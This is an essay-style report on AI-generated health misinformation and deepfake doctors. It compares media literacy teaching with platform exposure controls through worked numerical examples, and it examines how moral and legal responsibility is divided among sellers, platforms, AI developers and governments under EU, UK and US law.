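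System-level (s-frame) measures can fail too, as Chater and Loewenstein acknowledge. Facebook removed vaccine misinformation, but engagement with anti-vaccine pages did not clearly fall. A new law may also take years to pass, whereas a teacher can start a literacy course next term.

### Measures that help the better-off most

A measure can improve health overall and still widen the gap between rich and poor if it helps the rich more. Researchers call this an intervention-generated inequality. Adams and colleagues use folic acid, which women need before and during early pregnancy, to illustrate how this can happen. A leaflet works only if a woman sees it, reads it, understands it, buys the supplement and takes it. If 20% of women drop out at each step, about 33% reach the end (0.8⁵). If millers add folic acid to flour, women only have to keep eating bread, so 80% would benefit at the same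 dropout rate.

When an intervention requires people to complete several steps, small differences between groups at each step multiply. Suppose taking a folic acid supplement requires five steps, and 90% of richer women and 80% of poorer women complete each one. Then 59% of the richer women and 33% of the poorer women would take the supplement. Adams and colleagues cite evidence that information campaigns about folic acid widened inequalities more than adding it to food did. A media literacy course also requires several steps, since people have to enrol, attend, understand, remember and then recognise a false claim while scrolling.

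In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues looked for wider evidence in 12 systematic reviews from high-income countries. The table gives some of their findings.

| Measure | Effect on the gap between richer and poorer groups |
|---|---|
| Mass media campaigns against smoking | Widened it |
| Workplace smoking bans | Widened it |
| Higher tobacco prices | Narrowed it by income and occupation, but widened it by education |
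| Free folic acid supplements | Narrowed it, in one study |
| Health warnings on tobacco | No difference |
| Restrictions on tobacco advertising | No data |

Lorenc and colleagues tentatively conclude that measures aimed at individuals are more likely to widen inequality than social or policy measures. Smoking bans are an exception because they don't depend on anyone learning anything. The lack of data on tobacco advertising restrictions is especially unhelpful here, since they are the closest equivalent to restrictions on supplement advertisements.

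Newer reviews partly support the theory. Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026), in *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, combined 35 systematic reviews and found that measures requiring little individual effort reduced inequality most consistently. Educational programmes could widen inequality unless they were tailored to disadvantaged groups. However, Hayre and colleagues rated only three of the reviews as high quality.

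Other researchers found less difference. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries* (2018) reports that some population policies reduced inequality, some had no effect and others appeared to increase it. *Socio‐economic inequalities in the effectiveness of workplace health promotion programmes* (2020) notes that in several reviews, most studies found no difference in effect between socioeconomic groups.

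Supply-side controls require no effort from the viewer, but they could still create inequalities of their own. Malkoç points out that platforms have the fewest moderators and the weakest coverage of local languages in poorer countries. A Hausa speaker in Nigeria might therefore see fake doctors that the same platform would have removed in English.

### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. People in a country see false health videos 1,000,000 times in a month. They believe the claim 5% of the time, and 10% of the believers act on it, perhaps by buying a useless product or skipping a medicine:

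1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5,000 harmful acts

John and colleagues use two terms from toxicology that fit this formula. Downranking reduces the "dose" of misinformation, which is the first number, and literacy teaching reduces people's "receptivity", which is the second.

Suppose 1 million views of AI-generated health misinformation lead 5,000 people to act on it. A literacy course that reaches 20% of people and cuts belief among them by a quarter would cut total belief by 5% and prevent 250 of those acts. A platform control that cuts exposure by 40% would remove 400,000 views, but if a quarter of those moved to other sites, 700,000 views and 3,500 acts would remain. The control would therefore prevent 1,500 acts.

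Doing both prevents 1,675 acts, slightly fewer than the sum of the separate effects, because the supply-side controls stop some people from seeing videos that the lessons would have protected them against.

| Measure | Harmful acts remaining | Acts prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | – |
| Literacy course for a random 20% of people | 4,750 | 250 |
| Exposure control | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Both | 3,325 | 1,675 |
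| Literacy course for the 20% who see the most, if they get 80% of the views | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Exposure control and the course for that 20% | 2,800 | 2,200 |

Low reach limits the literacy course more than weak teaching does. A course that ended all belief among a random 20% of people would prevent 1,000 acts, while one that reached everyone and cut belief by a quarter would prevent 1,250.

The comparison changes if exposure is concentrated among a small share of users, as Budak and colleagues concluded it was for much online misinformation. If 20% of users receive 80% of the views, teaching only them prevents 1,000 acts, four times as many as teaching the same number of randomly chosen users. The course would match the exposure control if it cut their belief by 37.5% instead of 25%.

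A high-risk strategy can therefore compete when exposure is concentrated in a small group and that group will accept help. The second condition may be harder to meet. When Kurek and colleagues advertised better sources to followers of accounts that had spread health misinformation, almost nobody followed those sources. Newly diagnosed patients might be more receptive, and clinics already know who they are, but these patients do not necessarily see the most false videos.

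The exposure control's advantage depends on the assumed 40% cut, which may be too high. Meta's own tests of advertiser verification cut scam advertisements by at most 29%. A cut of that size would prevent about 1,090 acts if a quarter of the lost views moved elsewhere. Li and Gao's simulated ranking rule cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%, which would prevent 400 acts if none of the lost views moved elsewhere. A control that cut exposure by 10% would prevent 250 acts if half of the lost views moved elsewhere, the same number as giving the course to a random 20% of people.

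### Combining measures

In the worked example, the combined measures achieve slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. When posts spread from person to person, they can achieve more. If each round of sharing reached 1.2 times as many new viewers as the last, a video that started with 1,000 viewers would reach about 6,200 people in the tenth round. A measure that cut sharing by 10% would lower the multiplier to 1.08, and the tenth round would reach about 2,200. A second measure of the same strength would lower it to 0.97, so the audience would shrink with each round, to about 750 in the tenth.

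Researchers reached a similar conclusion in 2022 using a simulation based on infectious disease research, which they fitted to 10.5 million tweets about misinformation during the 2020 American election. They found that commonly proposed measures were unlikely to work well alone, but combining them could substantially reduce the spread of misinformation.

The simulation concerned political posts on Twitter from before the current generation of AI video tools. Many AI-generated doctors reach viewers through a platform's recommendations, with little sharing between friends, so combining interventions against them may have benefits closer to those in the worked example. *Modeling infodemics on a global scale* (2026) also cautions that methods for managing epidemics may not be enough for floods of information. Unlike a virus, a false claim can have an author who rewrites it when a platform blocks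 it.

### Test scores and view counts

The 25% fall in belief and the 40% fall in exposure are invented figures, partly because researchers measure media literacy and supply-side controls differently. Literacy trials mostly report test scores, while platform studies count posts, reactions or advertisements. Neither kind of study usually records whether someone bought a supplement or stopped a treatment.

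Converting a test score into a change in belief requires an assumption, such as that susceptibility to a claim follows a bell curve and everyone beyond a certain point believes it. The Bihar course improved judgement of health stories by 0.32 SD. If susceptibility fell by the same amount, belief in a widely accepted claim would fall from 50% to 37%, a loss of a quarter of its believers. Belief in a less convincing claim would fall from 5% to 2.5%, a loss of half. The same course could therefore remove twice as large a share of believers from an unconvincing claim as from a convincing one. The Bihar test also measured how well students separated true stories from false ones, which is not the same as susceptibility to one persuasive video.

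Chater and Loewenstein point out that researchers can easily assign individuals to a lesson at random, but can rarely change the system for only part of a population. Governments that trust only randomised trials will therefore see more evidence for media literacy lessons than for supply-side controls, whichever works better.

Platforms are a partial exception, because they can randomly give some users a different feed. Such a trial would measure exposure well, and a follow-up survey could measure belief. But the trial might overestimate the long-term benefit, because sellers have little reason to change their tactics while a new rule affects only 1% of users. Once the rule covers everyone, they have to find a way around it or lose their income.

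### Tobacco, seat belts and salt

Some of public health's successes came from measures that don't depend mainly on advice. Frieden describes tobacco taxes, smoke-free workplaces, and the removal of tobacco advertising as highly effective, especially alongside campaigns and treatment. He credits Finland's drop in salt intake, about 25% over 30 years, more to a better food environment than to individual willpower. *A conceptual framework for good preventive practices* (2024) includes seat belts among Rose's population measures, but distinguishes measures that add protection, as seat belts do, from those that remove a hazard, such as cutting salt. Removing a hazard may require laws that are hard to pass, but the benefits tend to last once the laws take effect.

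Supplement advertising is roughly like tobacco advertising, because someone pays to promote a product that can cause harm. Improving chatbots is roughly like reducing the salt in bread, because a few large companies can do it for millions of people, who don't have to change their habits.

Seat belts are the best argument for teaching people to protect themselves, because a belt takes seconds to fasten and works in much the same way in every crash. Checking health claims in videos is harder because the claims differ from one video to the next, and a viewer has to understand each one, such as a claim about insulin, to check it.

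The salt analogy also fails because no test can measure how misleading a video is, whereas a laboratory can measure the salt in a loaf and a government can set a limit in grams. Some of the most influential vaccine stories on Facebook were accurate reports with alarming headlines, and health authorities sometimes have to correct their own advice.

Restricting speech can take away something people value, whereas they lose little when a baker uses less salt. Facebook's vaccine rules coincided with the disappearance of some pro-vaccine pages as well as anti-vaccine ones. John and colleagues note that Republicans in the United States are especially likely to see removing false articles as censorship, so removing posts can reduce trust in health agencies. Adams and colleagues offer a more hopeful precedent in England's ban on smoking in public places, which became more acceptable to the public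 after it took effect. Rules about speech may not follow that pattern, because people who feel censored may never see the benefit.

Suppliers of both food and health misinformation adapt to controls. Adams and colleagues warn that food companies may have the resources to get around public health rules or undermine them. But a food company has factories, a brand and a known address, while a seller using a fake doctor can open a new account.

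These differences weaken the analogy most for unpaid opinion posts and least for advertisements that impersonate a real doctor or invent one, since a platform can reject those advertisements without judging the medical claim.

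## Who should be responsible?

Beth Holland has lipedema, a chronic condition that causes swelling, abnormal fat and reduced mobility. On Facebook she found an advertisement in which a deepfake of her own doctor recommended a cream. She paid $300 for the cream, which did nothing, and her credit card company later refunded her, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026).

The seller lied to Holland, an AI tool produced the fake, Facebook sold the advertising space, and Holland chose to buy. All of them contributed to the loss, but that doesn't make them equally responsible.

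### Cause, blame and legal duty

A person or company is causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without them. That includes Holland, so we can't decide whom to hold to account from causal responsibility alone. People are morally responsible, and deserve blame, only if they knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and could have acted differently. Holland had little reason to doubt her own doctor. Legal responsibility is whatever a court or regulator can enforce, and it doesn't always match moral responsibility. Holland's card company had to sort out the refund although it had deceived nobody.

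A party can have a duty to prevent future harm without deserving blame for past harm. Such a duty usually has one of four grounds: causing the harm, profiting from it, being able to prevent it most easily, or having accepted a role that includes preventing it.

| Party | Causes the harm? | Profits from it? | Can prevent it cheaply? | Has accepted the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Yes, directly | Yes | Yes, by telling the truth | Yes; anyone who sells a remedy should describe it honestly |
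| AI developers | Sometimes, by supplying the tool | A little, from subscriptions | Yes for tools they run; no for models that people have downloaded | Partly, in their rules for users |
| Platforms | Often, by recommending or advertising the video | Yes | Yes for advertisements; less so for disputed claims | Partly; they ban scams but don't claim medical expertise |
| Health bodies | Rarely | No | Partly, by confirming who is a registered doctor | Yes |
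| Schools | No | No | Slowly, and only for their students | Yes, for teaching |
| Governments | Sometimes, by leaving gaps in the law | No | Partly, by making rules that bind everyone | Yes |
| Users | Sometimes, by sharing | Rarely | Yes for one video, no for hundreds | Only towards people who rely on them |

Sellers deserve most of the blame because they meet all four tests. They are also the hardest to find, so most of the argument is about the other parties.

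An AI developer's share of responsibility depends on what its tool did. A company whose software clones a professor's voice without asking for consent contributes more to a deepfake than one whose chatbot helped with the script. Health bodies have a duty to counter misinformation because of their role. The World Medical Association, which represents national medical associations, lists opposing misinformation among the aims of its social media policy.

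A duty placed on the profession shouldn't fall on each doctor individually. Divya Perumal, a New Zealand eye specialist, learned in May 2026 that a Facebook advertisement was using a fake of her to sell a cure for glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. She contacted the police, the national online safety agency and two professional bodies. But she couldn't report the advertisement to Meta, because the form, which only Meta could fix, required a web address and the advertisement had no ordinary one.

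### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. A viewer could check a single video in three minutes, but the "Felipe Nutrition" video about replacing diabetes drugs had 3.1 million views. A three-minute check for each view would take 155,000 hours, or about 78 years of full-time work. A platform employee could spend a whole day checking the video and still use far less time.

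People do little better than chance at spotting fakes, so many viewers would misjudge them. According to SmarterArticles, "trust nothing, verify everything" is sound advice for a company's security team but an unreasonable demand on a chronically ill person late at night.

Users still have some duties that nobody else can carry out. A platform can't see which tablets a man takes, so only he can ask a pharmacist before he stops taking them. He can also avoid forwarding a supposed cure to a sick relative without checking it.

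The American judge Learned Hand expressed a related idea as a formula in 1947. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the expected harm, its burden should be compared with that part.

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and in the company's tests verification cut scam advertisements by up to 29%. If users' losses also fell by 29%, verification would be worth its cost once those losses exceeded about $6.9 billion a year ($2 billion ÷ 0.29). The actual losses are unknown, but "higher risk" scam advertisements were bringing Meta about $7 billion a year, and the advertisers would be unlikely to have kept paying that unless they were taking more from buyers.

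This calculation is rough. It covers all scams, not only health scams, and some of the suspect advertisers may have been honest. It doesn't account for scams that would move elsewhere or honest advertisers who would leave rather than verify. On the other hand, it counts the whole $2 billion as one year's cost and leaves out any damage to health. Meta has a reason to delay even a worthwhile precaution, because it pays for the checks while users bear most of the losses.

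### Does teaching people shift the blame to them?

Public health researchers use the term "commercial determinants of health" for the ways companies affect health, including through products, marketing and lobbying. Many of these researchers argue that industries prefer education about personal choice to rules on what they sell. Alcohol companies, for instance, support campaigns that urge people to drink responsibly. Chater and Loewenstein make a similar point about BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

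Critics of media literacy see the same shift of responsibility to individuals online. A London School of Economics blog post calls it "responsibilising" the individual, and says that policymakers who look to education to solve platforms' problems hand those problems to users, often without meaning to. *The Promises, Challenges, and Futures of Media Literacy* (Bulger and Davison, 2018) found that most training focuses on individual responsibility and neglects the roles of governments and technology companies. It adds that personalised feeds make the individual's job harder. For example, a woman who sees ten videos praising soursop can't tell which videos the platform left out.

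Companies do promote media literacy. Bulger and Davison mention a 2017 Facebook project whose aims included improving its users' media literacy. When Hallam published its findings on fake doctors in July 2026, TikTok replied that it invests in AI literacy resources and labelling and removes harmful health misinformation, according to a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. So TikTok wasn't offering literacy as the only answer. A company may also support literacy lessons because they help.

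danah boyd, who founded the research institute Data & Society and writes her name in lower case, has a deeper objection. In her view, teaching people to doubt what they see can drive them towards worse sources. boyd (2018), in *You Think You Want Media Literacy… Do You?*, describes advertisements by the Russian broadcaster RT that invited viewers to "question more", including about climate change. She had asked in an earlier essay, *Has media literacy become self-destructive?* (2017), whether Americans had become too distrustful of experts.

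The fake Perumal similarly told viewers that the medical industry was a cartel hiding a cure. A lesson that teaches only suspicion of powerful institutions could make that claim more convincing. The Informed Health Choices lessons are less likely to do so because they teach students to demand a fair comparison from anyone who recommends a treatment, including someone who claims to be exposing a cartel.

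boyd also argues that many people who post falsehoods know the claims are untrue or don't care, because they want to show which side they are on. This is probably less common among patients looking for a treatment. Both boyd and Bulger and Davison were writing mainly about political news, before generative AI.

Defenders of media literacy reply that people need the skill whatever platforms do, since false cures also spread in private conversations. John Milton made a version of this argument in 1644, when he opposed censorship and wanted education to prepare people for bad ideas. Bulger and Davison also report some lasting benefits. Researchers followed 627 German students for up to 30 months and found that those who took a five-week course on violence in the media reported less physical aggression.

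MediaSmarts, a Canadian media literacy organisation, accepts in *Can Media Literacy Backfire?* that bad teaching can do harm, for example by ignoring how well sellers of disinformation copy the traditional signs of reliability.

The blame-shifting critique is therefore a good argument against offering lessons instead of rules, but a weak one against offering lessons at all. One reply to boyd, listed by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe, is titled *I do want media literacy… and more*. A practical test is who bears the loss when a lesson fails. A platform that funds courses and also verifies its advertisers or refunds victims isn't shifting the loss to users, but one that funds courses while lobbying against rules requiring those protections probably is.

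### Should companies and governments decide what is true in medicine?

The case against stronger controls draws heavily on the COVID-19 pandemic. Douek (2025) explains in *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation* that platforms had mostly refused to remove posts just because they were false. They made an exception for COVID-19 in 2020 because false claims could quickly cause physical harm, and because the platforms thought health authorities could settle the facts.

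The authorities sometimes changed their advice. The World Health Organization and the US Surgeon General first told the public that masks were unnecessary, and some platforms banned advertisements for them. Within months many places required masks, and the platforms had to reverse their rules. In 2021 Facebook banned the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, then lifted the ban after about four months. Twitter and YouTube had allowed the claim throughout, which made it harder to believe that companies were simply following the science.

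Platforms also went beyond their original reason for acting. Removing advice to drink a harmful "cure" may protect people who don't know it is dangerous. Some platforms removed rumours about 5G too, although the link to physical harm was much weaker and anyone who burned a phone mast because of them knew they were damaging property.

Fact-checkers can correct even a medical journal. In November 2021 the BMJ published an investigation into data problems in Pfizer's vaccine trial. *Viral Suppression*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Facebook's fact-checkers labelled the investigation "missing context" and that people who tried to share it received a warning.

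Government pressure is another danger. White House and public health officials discussed COVID-19 posts with the platforms, which said they made their own decisions. The public couldn't easily tell whether that was true. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* that the plaintiffs suing over this pressure lacked standing, so it didn't decide whether the officials had broken the law. The same year, Florida's health department told television stations that a campaign's advertisement supporting abortion rights was a "sanitary nuisance". A federal court found that the department had violated the campaign's right to free speech.

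A government's power to define misinformation also passes to the next government. In 2021 two Democratic senators proposed a bill, which never passed, to make platforms liable for some health misinformation, which the health secretary would help define. In November 2024 Donald Trump nominated Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, as health secretary, and Kennedy took office in 2025. Techdirt's *Dear Senators Klobuchar & Lujan* (2024) pointed out that the bill would have given this power to Kennedy.

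Douek argues that people have more reason to believe an expert consensus if they can see that it has survived open challenge. Removing a challenge may make it look like forbidden knowledge and increase demand for it. Doctors can enforce standards on each other because they share methods of judging evidence and owe duties to their patients. Platforms have no such shared methods, so people who already distrust them may take a removal as proof of bias.

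The evidence for this effect on trust is weaker than the argument for it. Researchers found signs of a backlash among vaccine sceptics on Twitter, but couldn't show that moderation caused it. Leaving false claims online can also cause harm. Douek cites an estimate that as many as 12 million Americans may have gone without a COVID-19 vaccine because of misinformation, leading to about 300 deaths a day. Haupt (2024) argues that American free-speech law is poorly suited to online speech and may damage public health.

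Douek supports stricter rules for advertisements, more data for researchers, and the removal of posts with a direct link to serious physical harm. She also wants platforms to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who talk to governments. This separation would cost little and wouldn't require anyone to settle a medical dispute.

### Why fraud is easier to judge than sincere belief

Even American law, which protects false speech more than most, allows governments to punish fraud. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals but accepted that laws against fraud and defamation are valid. False claims made to sell a product also get no constitutional protection, because buyers depend on sellers, who know more about the product.

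| Case | What is false | What a platform has to check |
|---|---|---|
| A deepfake of a real doctor sells a cream | The endorsement | Whether the doctor agreed |
| An invented doctor earns commission on a supplement | The identity and qualifications | The medical register |
| A real influencer sells a useless remedy | The claim about the product | The seller's evidence |
| A patient sincerely says that a diet cured her | Perhaps the explanation | A medical question, with no sale involved |

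A platform can decide the first two cases without judging any medical claim. In the third, the platform or a regulator can reasonably ask the seller for evidence, because the seller is making money. In the fourth, the patient may be wrong about the diet but right that she got better, and deleting her post would stop her from describing her own experience.

Paid promotion is easier to restrict because refusing an advertisement doesn't stop anyone from speaking. Impersonation is also easier to restrict because people can make the same claims as themselves. If TikTok removed an AI-generated cardiologist promoting an alkaline diet, the man who posted it could still praise the diet under his own name if he sincerely believed in it.

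A rule against false medical titles wouldn't cover a fake monk who sells nothing, earns money from views and gives only vague advice about food. Whether a post should be removed can also depend on its context. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, overturned the removal of a post about a supposed COVID-19 cure. Douek thinks such a post may deserve to stay online if it is part of a political argument over access to a drug that people can't readily get.

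Free-speech law generally protects a doctor who gives bad advice to millions of viewers, but a doctor who gives the same advice to one patient can face punishment. Haupt calls this the "Dr. Oz paradox", after the television doctor Mehmet Oz. The law makes the distinction because a patient relies on a doctor's judgement about their own case. An AI-generated doctor that answers individual questions would blur that distinction.

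### How the law divides the burden in late 2026

*Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation* (Meese and Tan, 2026) identifies preventing or reducing harm as a central concern of the many recent laws on false information. Those laws place the duty to prevent harm on different parties.

| Place | What platforms must do | Main gap for false health claims |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Act on notices of illegal content; the largest must also reduce risks to public health | Many false health claims are legal |
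| United Kingdom | Deal with illegal content and protect children | No general duty over legal falsehoods that adults see |
| United States | Very little, because federal law protects platforms from most lawsuits over users' posts | Victims usually have to pursue the seller |

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to treating health misinformation as a problem with the whole system. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services could harm public health and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. They don't have to check every post or remove legal falsehoods. A platform could instead reduce the risk by changing what it recommends. The European Commission applied these duties in its preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements.

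EU food law already bans sellers from claiming that a food or supplement can prevent, treat or cure a disease. "Dr Alejandro Gómez" would probably break that rule if he sold the fruits that supposedly starve cancer cells. It is less clear whether selling an ebook about them would.

Britain's Online Safety Act is narrower because the government dropped a plan to regulate content that was legal but harmful to adults before Parliament passed the Act in 2023. The Act makes it a crime to send a message that the sender knows is false in order to cause physical or psychological harm. This excludes people who believe the claim and most sellers, who want money rather than to injure anyone. Platforms must also tackle fraud, so the Act could still apply to a fake doctor selling a worthless product. They must protect children from content that encourages them to swallow or inhale harmful substances.

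British doctors have other legal options. CMS's *Deepfake ‘doctors’* (2026), a law firm's note on the Taylor-Robinson case, lists privacy, defamation and "passing off", which covers false endorsements. It adds that consumer and advertising law may apply, and that both creators and platforms could face consequences. But privacy, defamation and passing off protect the doctor rather than the deceived patient, and nobody can sue on behalf of an invented expert, so a regulator has to act in those cases.

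In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of something its users wrote. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment also protects platforms' right to choose what appears in their main feeds. A government therefore can't easily order a platform to remove or keep anti-vaccine posts.

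Section 230 may give platforms less protection for advertising. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness, and in June 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue because Meta's advertising tools might have contributed to the content. Whether a platform's tools contributed matters more now that AI writes advertisements. In Horwitz's test, Meta's tools offered new versions of his fake investment scheme. A company may also find it hard to argue that somebody else wrote its chatbot's answers, because they come from its own system. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects companies in either situation.

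American sellers have less protection because the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive product claims. Leah Fowler, Max Helveston and Zoë Robinson explore whether injured people could sue influencers, according to Private Law Theory's *Using Private Law to Combat Influencers’ Health Misinformation*. Patients would need to find the person they were suing, so a lawsuit would work better against a famous podcaster than against an anonymous account.

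Several states have passed laws on AI that poses as a clinician. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI systems from using titles or phrases that falsely imply a healthcare licence, and lets the state's licensing boards enforce the ban. *American Medical Association Shares Framework to Address the Escalating Risk* (Narang, 2026) also lists laws in Oregon and Nebraska and a lawsuit by Pennsylvania's governor against the chatbot company Character.AI. These measures mainly concern chatbots. It is unclear whether California's law would apply to someone who used an ordinary video tool to make a video of a fake doctor.

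California also tried to regulate human doctors' advice with a 2022 law that made it professional misconduct to give patients COVID-19 information that contradicted the scientific consensus. One federal judge upheld the law and another found it too vague, and the state repealed it in 2023. The AI law is easier to defend because officials can check whether a chatbot has a medical licence without deciding what scientists agree on.

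Legal protection for a person's face and voice remains patchy. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid complaint, but it doesn't cover a fake endorsement of a cream. The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's voice and likeness. In June 2026, the American Medical Association was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

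SmarterArticles reports that in October 2026 the Delhi High Court permanently barred accounts from using AI fakes of the heart surgeon Devi Shetty to promote cures for diabetes and high blood pressure. An earlier order had required Meta and Google to remove the videos and disclose who was behind the accounts. Unlike a takedown alone, disclosure could help a victim or regulator reach the seller. But a famous surgeon can afford a court case more easily than most doctors.

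### What medical bodies and the public want

The AMA's 2026 framework, *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, is the most detailed proposal from a medical body. The AMA wants to ban the use of a doctor's identity in misleading AI content without specific consent, which the doctor could withdraw. Health advertisers would have to check that the doctor had agreed. Platforms, hospitals and AI companies would share responsibility for preventing impersonation, and doctors would not have to search for fakes of themselves.

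Shared responsibility can let each company wait for the others to act. The AMA tries to avoid this by asking for fixed deadlines and a federal agency that could investigate, seek fines, order corrections and publish yearly figures on takedowns. Shannon Curtis, who leads the AMA's digital health policy development, told Narang that she wants legal requirements for platforms that host the fakes. In an announcement, the AMA also called on federal and state lawmakers to act.

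The AMA has an interest in protecting its members' names, and most of the framework concerns real physicians. One proposal would go further and stop AI-generated content from using health professionals' titles. It would cover invented doctors, but without an exception it could also restrict a hospital's honestly labelled avatar.

In Britain, Emma Runswick of the British Medical Association said that TikTok and other platforms must do more, and warned that people could otherwise lose their health or even their lives. William Pett of Healthwatch England, which represents patients, stressed the danger to people who can't tell reliable information from commercial hype. The WMA (2026) wants governments, health authorities and doctors to work together against false health information and "the systems that produce it".

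Public opinion is harder to establish because general surveys rarely ask about AI-generated doctors. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information online, even if that limited people's freedom to publish or read it, and 55% wanted the government to do so. Support for both had slipped by 2025.

The question covered all kinds of false information, so the answers can't show how people would divide responsibility for an advertisement like the one that deceived Beth Holland. Someone who sees removing false articles as censorship might still want Facebook to find out who is selling the cream.
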